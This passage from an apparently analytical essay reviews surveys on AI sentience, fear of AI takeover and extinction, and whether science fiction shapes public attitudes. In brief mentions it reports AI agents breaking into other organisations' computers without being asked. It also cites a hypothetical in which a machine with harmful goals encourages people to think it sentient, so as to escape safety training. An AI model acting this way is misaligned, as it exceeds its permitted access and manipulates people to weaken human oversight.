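| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The typical respondent in both groups thought that current AI systems almost certainly felt nothing, but that later ones probably would. The average probabilities for 2024 were 12 per cent among researchers and 16 per cent among the public, higher than the medians because a minority gave large probabilities. The two groups disagreed most clearly about whether AI would never have feelings, which the public found more plausible than the researchers did.

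A majority of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any of the abilities that Dreksler and colleagues listed. The researchers are therefore more willing to accept the premise of *Blindsight*, that a creature can be brilliant and feel nothing. Someone who thinks good writing requires subjective experience may see a well-written chatbot reply as a sign that the chatbot has it.

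Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67 per cent for the public and 65 per cent for researchers. Both groups thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that anyone would be able to tell whether an AI had such experience. Louvois, the legal officer in "The Measure of a Man", required much less confidence than either group when she protected Data without knowing whether he had a soul.

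The longest-running survey on the subject is Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes its results for 2021 and 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest wave, a survey of 1,099 American adults in November and December 2024. The sample matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Seventeen per cent said that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent said they don't, and 38 per cent weren't sure. Asked whether such machines are possible, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent weren't sure.

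Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants. Only 11 per cent thought that sentient AIs exist, and 64 per cent thought they don't. Sixty-four per cent had also talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 per cent of the census-matched sample. Such experience may make people more sceptical, but the Prolific group was also less religious and more liberal, and Pauketat and colleagues could not explain most of the differences with the traits they measured. Findings about machine minds that come only from volunteers on such a site may not hold for the whole country.

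### Conscious, sentient or feeling

The share of people who attribute consciousness to machines depends on how researchers count uncertain answers. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a chatbot has experiences will probably say "no" or "not sure" when asked whether sentient AIs exist. But if a researcher counts every answer above zero, the same person is counted as attributing some consciousness to machines. Comșa (2026), reviewing such research in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a US study in which a majority gave large language models some possibility of consciousness. In another study, most users attributed at least a little consciousness to an early chatbot model, a voice assistant and a robot vacuum cleaner. These results are compatible with 45 per cent of Americans saying that no sentient AI exists.

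The wording of survey questions also matters. In science fiction, "sentient" suggests an impressive machine, and at Captain Picard's hearing it covered intelligence and self-awareness as well as consciousness. In AIMS it means only the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A respondent who forgets this definition and thinks of Data is answering a question about a much more impressive machine. The definition that Dreksler and colleagues used has the opposite risk, because it mentions visual and auditory experience, which respondents might attribute even to a phone with a camera.

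"Conscious" is a vaguer term than "feels pain". In Gray and colleagues' analysis, hunger, fear and pain fit the experience group most clearly, and consciousness ranked eighth of the group's eleven capacities. Some people may have understood "conscious" to mean knowing what one is doing, which is closer to agency.

In AIMS, people rate current AIs higher on thinking analytically and being rational than on experiencing emotions and having feelings. Pauketat and colleagues combine these ratings into an index of mind perception, which averaged about 46 out of 100 in the census-matched sample. Because the index combines two things that people judge separately, this score doesn't mean that people believe machines have nearly half a mind.

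Forecasts change even more with the wording of the question. AIMS asked people to guess how many years it would take for robots or AIs to become sentient, and the median answer in 2023 was five. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year by which AI would be as likely as not to have subjective experience, the median was 2050, a quarter of a century away. The AIMS question assumes that AI will become sentient, so people who doubt it still have to pick a number.

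The same problem affects some of the later survey's figures. Members of the public who were asked when the chance would reach 90 per cent gave a median of 2075, but those asked for the probability for 2100 gave only 60 per cent. The people who named a year could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn probably made their forecasts too early.

The answers still have value, because the public's doubt about present machines and its openness to future ones appear under every wording. But the exact percentages may not last. Caviola (2025) argues in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that people may not have thought deeply about the subject and that their attitudes may still be easy to change.

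### "More powerful than us"

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) is the best early survey of the fear of rebellion. It analysed the answers of 1,078 members of a market research panel, weighted to represent the UK. The survey described each of the eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme in a single sentence. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

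Forty-four per cent of respondents had heard of the uprising, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely and 16 per cent unlikely, so more than half gave neither answer. Between 20 and 23 per cent in each age group expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime.

But respondents saw the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us," which doesn't mention a revolt, a motive or a mind. Someone who pictured a very fast computer that always obeys could have called it likely, and so could someone who pictured Skynet. The 30 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of how many people expected a rebellion, and the real number may have been much lower.

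More people were concerned about obsolescence (51 per cent) and about alienation, in which people come to prefer AI to one another (also 51 per cent). The survey's sentence about obsolescence was clumsy because it combined relying too much on machines with losing jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues admit that this blurred the line between the two fears.

Respondents also disagreed with the scheme's treatment of dominance as a hope. Dominance, described as stronger military power through smarter weapons, concerned 34 per cent and excited only 17 per cent. Those who were concerned worried about the weapons themselves, whether or not they ever turned on their owners.

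Before the eight sentences, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter mentioned robots, and a few wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Of the fourteen who mentioned fiction, six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps just because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*.

### Extinction in the polls of 2026

Pollsters have recently asked more directly about the end of humanity. Nearly all the latest polls are American and date from September and October 2026, when AI companies were disclosing that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers and the companies' leaders were calling for a slower pace.

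The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These three groups add up to the 63 per cent in the title of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

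Two weeks later, from 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Of those polled, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked people to rate several risks, and 33 per cent called human extinction a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

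Most of the difference between the totals of 63, 73 and 33 per cent comes from the milder answers. The figures are 37, 38 and 33 per cent if one counts only people who saw a significant risk or near certainty, were very concerned, or said "high risk". So a little over a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously, and a similar number were uneasy about it. But people can be very concerned about extinction without expecting it, and perhaps should be even if the chance is one per cent.

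It is harder to say whether the news of that summer made people more afraid. Reuters and Ipsos have asked the same question repeatedly since March. The share who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest figure so far according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

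### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Most Americans want more control over AI, but support shrinks as the proposed measure becomes more drastic. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its title from the same poll. Hardly anyone objects to human control in principle, so the question about control measures how much people care about the subject rather than what they would give up for it.

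In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 55 per cent called slowing down a good thing, 13 per cent called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent favoured carrying on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, similarly finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

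Bans on particular kinds of AI seem to be an exception. In AIMS, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58 per cent in 2021, 61.5 per cent in the main 2023 wave, 69.5 per cent in a supplementary 2023 wave and 66 per cent in the census-matched sample of 2024. Anthis and colleagues also found that 63 per cent would ban AI smarter than humans. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban on AI with subjective experience, only 31 per cent of the public agreed and 41 per cent disagreed.

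Part of the gap comes from arithmetic. The AIMS percentages leave out people who have no opinion. If one does the same with the later survey and counts only those who agreed or disagreed, support rises to

31 / (31 + 41) = 43 per cent,

which is still about twenty points below AIMS. The rest probably has to do with what people thought they were approving. Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems, and 41 per cent agreed while 31 per cent disagreed. By the same calculation, that is 57 per cent, close to the AIMS results. Many people apparently would like nobody to build a machine that can suffer, but don't want the government to forbid it.

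The researchers were much less cautious. Two thirds disagreed with a government ban, and 59 per cent disagreed that developers should never build such systems.

### What people fear more than extinction

The table compares several fears using the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, and pairs each fear with a story whose plot depends on it.

| Risk from AI | Call it a high risk | A story about it |
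|---|---|---|
| Hacking secure computer systems | 73% | *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) |
| Eliminating many jobs | 65% | *R.U.R.* |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% | "With Folded Hands" |
| More economic inequality | 54% | *Loss of Sensation* |
| Human extinction | 33% | *The Terminator* |

Fiction has covered all five risks, but extinction, the most famous plot, ranks last. Many respondents presumably thought extinction would be worse than losing a job but less likely, and so rated it as a lower risk. The list also omits any risks the pollsters didn't think of.

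The fear of hacking resembles the stories, in which both the Cylons and Skynet defeat people by taking control of their computers. But it could also have come from the news, since in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. The fear of losing the ability to decide also fits the theme of control, but it doesn't involve a rebellion, because people hand over their decisions willingly, as Underhill's town did to the humanoids.

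The public and the best-known films differ most on work. *R.U.R.* is partly about jobs, but nobody in *2001* or *The Matrix* worries about being replaced by cheaper labour. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mainly American and British surveys, found that job losses were already among the most prominent risks people saw in AI, although most didn't expect to lose their own jobs in the next few years.

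Desmarais, in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, reports on a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public in Britain, published in May 2026. Seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses, and more than half expected widespread unemployment. One in five thought that this could lead to civil unrest, an uprising by people rather than machines.

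About two thirds of the respondents other than employers expected the gains from AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and corporations, and only 7 per cent of the general public thought that the gains would be shared fairly. Similarly, 74 per cent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac had little or no trust in the executives of AI companies. In an earlier survey, *Scary Robots*, 62 per cent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and many of them blamed business or government. Stories do include dangerous owners, such as Nathan in *Ex Machina* and the Tessier-Ashpools in *Neuromancer*, but the machine usually gets rid of the owner halfway through, which leaves the audience to worry about the machine.

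CBS News and Quinnipiac University both report that Americans are also more afraid of people who use AI than of AI acting alone. Commenting on Quinnipiac's results, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill describes the public as "much more worried" about harmful users. In Frank Herbert's original *Dune*, men with machines enslaved other people, which matches that fear better than the robot war in the prequel does.

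For *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Surprisingly, people rated police facial recognition as one of the two most beneficial on balance, along with detecting cancer risk from scans. They were most negative about driverless cars and mental health chatbots.

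This result fits Hermann's complaint that killer robots distract people from AI in policing, but people may simply want the police to catch criminals. The answers also depend on who expects to be watched. Fifty-seven per cent of people from Black minority ethnic groups were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the public as a whole.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who responded to the Associated Press poll, shows how fears from films and fears from daily life can coexist. He told a reporter that in the film *Terminator* robots came back and killed everybody, and that people relate to it. His main concern, however, was losing his job to a convoy of self-driving trucks on the motorway, so a researcher who counted only the film reference would have misclassified his answer.

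All these comparisons concern the United States and the United Kingdom. The review of earlier surveys found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI, so the ranking of fears may well differ there.

### Fear and sympathy together

In many of the stories, audiences who come to believe that a machine has a mind feel both sorrier for it and more afraid of it. The surveys suggest that the public reacts in a similar way. In the 2024 survey of subjective experience, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed.

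Both groups also tended to agree that such systems would deserve respect and some legal protection, though support for this was weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. They were more willing to give machines duties than freedoms. Strong majorities wanted machines to answer for their actions and behave honestly, but few wanted machines to vote.

AIMS has the same mixture. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, while 61.5 per cent in the main wave wanted to ban their development. The two groups must overlap, because the percentages add up to 132.5. The overlap would be at least 32.5 per cent if everyone had answered both questions, but the true minimum is somewhat lower because both figures leave out people with no opinion. Someone could consistently hold both views, for example by opposing the creation of sentient machines because others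 would mistreat them, as people mistreat Victor Frankenstein's creature.

Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample saw less mind in current machines than their census-matched sample did (41 points versus 46). It also showed less moral concern for AIs and felt less threatened by them. If belief in machine minds simply replaced fear with sympathy, the Prolific sample should have been more afraid. But the two samples differed in many other ways, so comparing their averages can't show that belief in a mind causes either moral concern or fear.

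A machine with experiences might seem more dangerous for at least two reasons. People may assume that whatever can feel will also want things for itself, as Roy Batty does. They may also take experience as a sign of greater ability, since many think a machine needs it to do a judge's job. If so, they are partly afraid of agency. Human likeness may be unsettling in itself, and *Feeling robots and human zombies* suggests that a robot that looks human may disturb people because it appears to have a human mind.

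Believing that a machine has a mind also affects how people deal with it. Comșa's review includes evidence that people who treat a chatbot as conscious may have longer and more meaningful conversations with it, and may be more easily manipulated by it. But one study she cites found that people who attributed more consciousness to an AI were less willing to follow its advice. Perhaps they suspected that it had interests of its own, or thought that a machine with feelings would be less objective.

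Caviola argues that if people mistook machines without feelings for sentient ones, they might object to safety training as brainwashing, and a machine with harmful goals could encourage the mistake to gain more freedom. Ava may have done this with Caleb. If people dismissed machines that were sentient, they could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Caviola adds that people might attribute sentience to the AIs they talk to but not to equally advanced ones that work in the background. In that case, chatbots would attract both sympathy and suspicion, and people would overlook systems such as those that run warehouses.

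## Whether the stories make people afraid

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, may have worried more because of the film, or he may have already been worried and used the film to explain his fear. Polls record what people fear but not how they came to fear it. Comparing people who have seen the film with people who haven't could help, but almost everyone in the second group also knows what the Terminator is.

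### Repetition and absorption

In the 1970s George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, proposed cultivation theory, the idea that people who watch a lot of television slowly come to believe that the world resembles what it repeatedly shows them. Someone who sees a murder on screen most evenings may overestimate the chance of meeting a murderer, even if no single programme has persuaded them. Gerbner had television as a whole in mind, but later researchers applied the theory to particular genres, because genres portray the world differently. The links they report between viewing and belief are usually weak, with correlations of around 0.1.

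Cultivation could make people afraid of AI only if films kept repeating the same message about it, and their message is only partly consistent. HAL and Skynet are famous villains, but anyone who watches much science fiction has also spent many hours watching friendly machines such as Data and R2-D2.

A single film might also change a belief if it absorbs the viewer. People absorbed in a story picture its scenes, feel for its characters and are less inclined to argue with it. A viewer worried about whether Sarah Connor will get out of the factory alive is unlikely to ask how a missile computer became self-aware. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, cite earlier research in which more absorbed people formed beliefs closer to the story's. Science fiction may change beliefs less than realistic stories do. In an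 experiment described by Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, people used claims from a story to answer questions about the real world, but less often if the story had a fantastic setting.

Absorption should have an effect by the end of a film, so researchers can look for it by showing people just one. Cultivation takes years, and researchers can't control what volunteers watch for that long, so the evidence for it comes from surveys of what people already watch.

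### The words "killer robots"

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether merely reminding people of the films changes their opinions, in an experiment they summarise on the politics site Good Authority. In 2013 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They called the weapons "killer robots" for some respondents, as campaigners for a ban do, and used a neutral name for others. They also asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

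Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and asking the film question first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

The order of the questions was random, so its effect on the fans is better evidence of a cause than the link between viewing and opposition. Even so, a result that appears in one small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in the whole. The lack of an overall effect shows that a reminder of the films changed few minds in 2013, but the films could have influenced people's opinions long before. A pollster's mention of *The Terminator* may add nothing for someone who has known about Skynet since childhood.

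Young and Carpenter also cite respondents' own explanations of their views to argue that Americans fear the weapons themselves. Few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. People don't always know what has influenced them, but it would be odd to dismiss someone's sensible reason for opposing a weapon because they have seen a film.

Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of this research, adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This could be because a film's message influences its viewers, or because people who distrust military technology enjoy films that match their views.

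### An evening with a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues came closer to testing the stories themselves by showing people a whole film, *Robot & Frank* (2012). In it, a retired jewel thief with mild dementia gets a robot carer from his son and teaches it to pick locks. When the police close in, the robot, very unlike HAL, urges Frank to erase its memory, which contains evidence against him, and he eventually does.

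The experimenters randomly assigned students to watch either this film or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who investigate a man who claims to be building a time machine. Afterwards the students rated from 1 to 5 how clear an idea they had of care robots, how well such robots fitted their principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later. The analysis covers 56 students, 41 of them women.

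Appel and colleagues did not find that the film made people significantly more willing to use a robot. Its viewers scored only 0.16 points higher on willingness than the other group, and with so few students the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.66. The film did give them a much clearer idea of what a care robot is, by a full point. Students with a clearer idea tended to think that such robots fitted their principles, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of this indirect route:

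1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30.

This is larger than the total difference of 0.16, so something else must have pulled the other way. The film's direct effect was 0.03, which leaves

0.16 − 0.03 − 0.30 = −0.17

for all the remaining routes. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also show people what they dislike about it. A student who had never thought about care robots might be put off by watching one manage an old man's diet. But the figures are too imprecise to show that this happened, and only the choice of film was random. Students who found care robots easy to understand may have liked them for reasons that had nothing to do with *Robot & Frank*.

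Two weeks later, the film's viewers still had a clearer idea of care robots, by 0.97 points, and were still not significantly more willing to use one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a film can give people a lasting idea of a machine, but it offers little evidence that a film changes whether they want one. It also doesn't support absorption as the explanation, since both films absorbed their audiences about equally, at roughly 5.2 out of 7, and the results didn't depend on how absorbed a student had been.

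Nobody in this experiment watched a frightening film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that did use frightening images. Participants read a text that presented AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, a danger nobody could control once it was loose. They also saw pictures of either helpful robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the Pandora's box text with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who got the progress text with the helpful robots.

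Pintér concludes from this that science fiction films may fundamentally influence how far the public accepts AI. That goes too far, because the participants saw pictures from films next to an argument, and the experiment didn't test the effect of watching a whole film, such as *The Terminator*, on its own. It does show that an image can reinforce a message, which is presumably the effect newspaper editors want when they illustrate an article about AI with a red-eyed skull.

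In another study in Pintér's review, researchers questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But the researchers hadn't asked the students what they thought beforehand and had no comparison group that hadn't watched the films, so the study can't show whether the films frightened the students, reassured them or had no effect.

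### What people watch and what they fear

Surveys can cover years of viewing and thousands of people, but their results differ on the direction of the link between viewing and fear. In 2015, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee asked 1,541 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how afraid they were of autonomous robots and AI. According to Pintér, those who watched more were moderately more afraid, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. This is the clearest result in favour of cultivation.

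Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films had less negative attitudes to robots. They asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and gave them a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The correlation between the number of films seen and the negative scores was −0.281, so the number of films accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

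Nearly half of these people filled in the questionnaire at a London event, where they had come in costume to see a film without being told its title. The film was *Blade Runner*, and they were also about to meet a robot that copied their facial expressions. People who dress up for an unknown film are hardly typical, and Riek and colleagues point out that science fiction fans are probably already interested in technology.

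Such self-selection can even reverse the apparent effect of the films. Suppose that fans would score 4 out of 10 for fear of AI if they had never seen a film about it, because they like technology, while everyone else scores 5. If the films add half a point, the fans end up at 4.5. A survey would find that fans are less afraid than other people, although the films had made them more afraid. In general,

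observed difference = effect of the films + difference without the films,

which in this invented case is −0.5 = 0.5 − 1. The surveys by Riek's and Liang's teams might therefore both be right about their own respondents and still say little about what the films did to them. Adjusting for age or education helps only if those traits capture the liking for technology that sent people to the films.

The choice of films matters too. When Riek and colleagues looked at the films individually, people who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E* had slightly warmer attitudes toward robots. Having seen *Terminator* or *2001* made no significant difference. But researchers disagree about which films are friendly to robots. Riek and colleagues counted Spielberg's *A.I.* as a negative portrayal, whereas Brewer and colleagues cite its robots as an example of helpful and even heroic AI.

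### Following the same people for six months

Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem of self-selection by surveying the same people twice. They questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, so they could test whether science fiction viewers became more or less supportive of AI over the six months, whatever their initial views.

On the whole, they did neither. How much science fiction people watched had no significant link with their support for AI in March, or with how that support changed. The picture was different for people who also followed technology news or often talked about technology. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in viewing went with a change in later support of about

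0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T,

where N is how often someone followed technology news and T is how often they talked about technology, each from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who followed the news daily but rarely talked about technology, each step added 0.20. For someone who talked about it daily and rarely followed the news, each step subtracted 0.25. For someone who did both every day, the two influences nearly cancelled out, leaving −0.07.

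Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the friendly machines on screen seem more plausible and the menacing ones exaggerated. Conversation may have favoured the menacing ones because they are more fun to talk about. Both are reasonable guesses, but nobody recorded the conversations. The combinations also explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in support, so they can't explain much of why people accept or reject AI.

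If cultivation is slow, a six-month study will miss most of it. By March 2020 most adults had been watching films for decades, so any effect of those films was already part of their first answer. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted for that answer, they removed self-selection but also most of any effect of cultivation.

In their first survey, they asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *Terminator* or Skynet. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control. People who did describe it that way were less supportive of AI, whereas people who mentioned science fiction were not. Thinking of a film first was evidently not always a sign of fear.

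### Believing what is on the screen

The effect may depend on whether people believe the films, not on how many they watch. Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 and asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. The table uses their published counts to compare the 455 people who agreed and the 175 who disagreed. The last two rows leave out people who were neutral about the belief in that row.

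| Belief about real AI | Thought screen AI realistic | Thought it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an emotional relationship with one | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

People who believed the films were somewhat more likely to expect a takeover, but they were also much more optimistic. They thought less about jobs and surveillance, which fits Hermann's complaint that fiction distracts people from the harms of real systems. The five-point gap in the first row could be due to chance if one compares only these two groups, but Nader and colleagues report a significant link, perhaps because their test included people who were undecided about the films.

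The belief could also come first. In *Her*, a man falls in love with his operating system, and someone who already thinks AI will soon be powerful has good reason to find the film realistic. And people who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

All these surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most respondents had never talked with a capable AI, and many may have seen one only in films. If stories strongly affected fear, the effect should have been easiest to find then.

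### The imagination gap

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about AI, but they can't measure the films' effect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 students in Budapest in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025, none of whom were studying science or technology. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

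Students readily described bad futures, with cities in flames, wars between humans and robots, and machine dictatorships. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others described robots that did the washing-up or a house that obeyed spoken commands, which are similar to products already on sale.

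People find bad AI futures easier to picture in detail than good ones. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap, and think it exists because films have supplied ready-made plots for the bad futures. *The Matrix* provides a villain, a turning point and a way for ordinary people to live under the machines. A student who wants to describe a world where AI has made everyone's life better has to invent the plot and the way people live.

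Most of the 60 students said that science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they put the worst outcomes a century or two away. Only six thought it entirely unrealistic, but only two thought it highly realistic, so the gap doesn't mean that the students believed the films. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more hopeful about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

Students could be influenced by the films without having seen them. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven brought it up anyway. This is a serious problem for every survey that compares viewers with non-viewers. If the story reaches people through jokes and memes, the non-viewers have been exposed to it too, and the comparison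 will understate its effect.

Students in the second round relied less on films and more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar programs. They also talked more about misinformation and jobs. After using AI, some thought the films were exaggerated, while others found them more believable because a computer could now hold a conversation. The students still described good futures in fairly little detail, despite their familiarity with the technology.

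The interviews are convincing evidence that the gap exists among these students, but weaker evidence that science fiction causes it. Bad futures may be easier to describe in any field, because disasters provide events to describe and a good life consists mostly of avoiding them. One student similarly said that a negative vision had more potential for drama. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same questions about a technology with few famous films, such as better batteries. If people described a battery disaster as vividly as a robot war, that would be evidence against films being the cause.

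Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't picture a good future will not work towards one. They recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. The exercise may well produce more detailed hopes, but their interviews can't show whether people with such hopes would act differently.

### Fear, support, expectation and imagination

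The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. They measured fear, opinions about what society should do, judgements of how likely something is, and the ability to imagine it. One person can combine these in any way. A *Star Trek* fan might want more money for AI research and put the chance of a robot war at one per cent, yet feel sick at the thought of one and be able to describe it in detail.

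The strongest evidence is that the stories shape what people imagine. A randomly chosen film gave students a clearer idea of a care robot for at least two weeks, frequent viewers were quicker to think of films, and the Hungarian students based their imagined disasters on film plots. There is much weaker evidence that the stories change what people expect. Viewers mostly discount what they see, and even people who call screen AI realistic are only slightly more likely to expect a takeover. Support for AI has no consistent link with watching science fiction, although heavy viewers in one survey were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Liang and Lee found a moderate link between science fiction and fear, but self-selection could explain it. The warmer attitudes in Riek and colleagues' survey don't directly contradict that link, since someone can be comfortable around robots and still be afraid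 of AI.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to judge an event as more likely if examples of it come to mind easily, so films may still affect what people expect. One of the Hungarian students said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but that when she considered it she didn't think it would happen that way. She had most of an hour to reconsider, whereas someone who answers an online poll in a few seconds may report the first image that comes to mind. Films could therefore raise the level of fear in polls without changing people's considered beliefs much.

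People can also blame the films too readily. Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain on subjects such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, and Pintér reports that participants often cited science fiction ironically or to illustrate a point. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an excuse not to answer the public's objections, by attributing its fears to films. Vicsek and Pinter also see a danger that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like a film plot, in which case stories could make them less afraid than they should be.

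### An experiment that could settle more of it

A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch several films over several months. One group would watch frightening films about AI, a second friendly films about AI, a third frightening films about other things, such as sharks or epidemics, and a fourth films that were neither frightening nor about AI. The third group is necessary because frightening films might make people more anxious about everything, not just AI. Each group would need a variety of films so that the result didn't depend on a single film or character.

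The researchers would have to measure fear, support, expectations and imagination separately, before the first film and again a week, a month and a year after the last. They should mix the questions about AI with questions on other subjects so that participants don't guess what the experiment is about. To test imagination, they could ask everyone to describe a good future and a bad one. People who don't know which films each participant saw could then score the descriptions for detail.

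It would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16/d²

people in each, where d is the difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally vary. With about 28 students in each group, Appel and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be an enormous effect for one film. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, closer to what cultivation researchers usually report, needs 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 for the four.

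An experiment that showed people a few more films would only measure how those films affect people who have known about killer robots since childhood. Economists have estimated the effects of television by comparing American towns that got it in different years, but researchers can no longer do this for *The Terminator* because it is already available in every town. They could start with children who have seen few such films, although parents might reasonably object to an experiment that tests whether the films frighten their children.

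## How the stories are used in news and politics

Reporters, officials and campaigners find the films useful, whether or not they frighten anyone, because a title such as *The Terminator* brings a whole plot to mind. But a speaker may mean only one part of the plot, such as a weapon that chooses its own targets, while listeners may also think of the rest, including a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers.

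### Reagan's question

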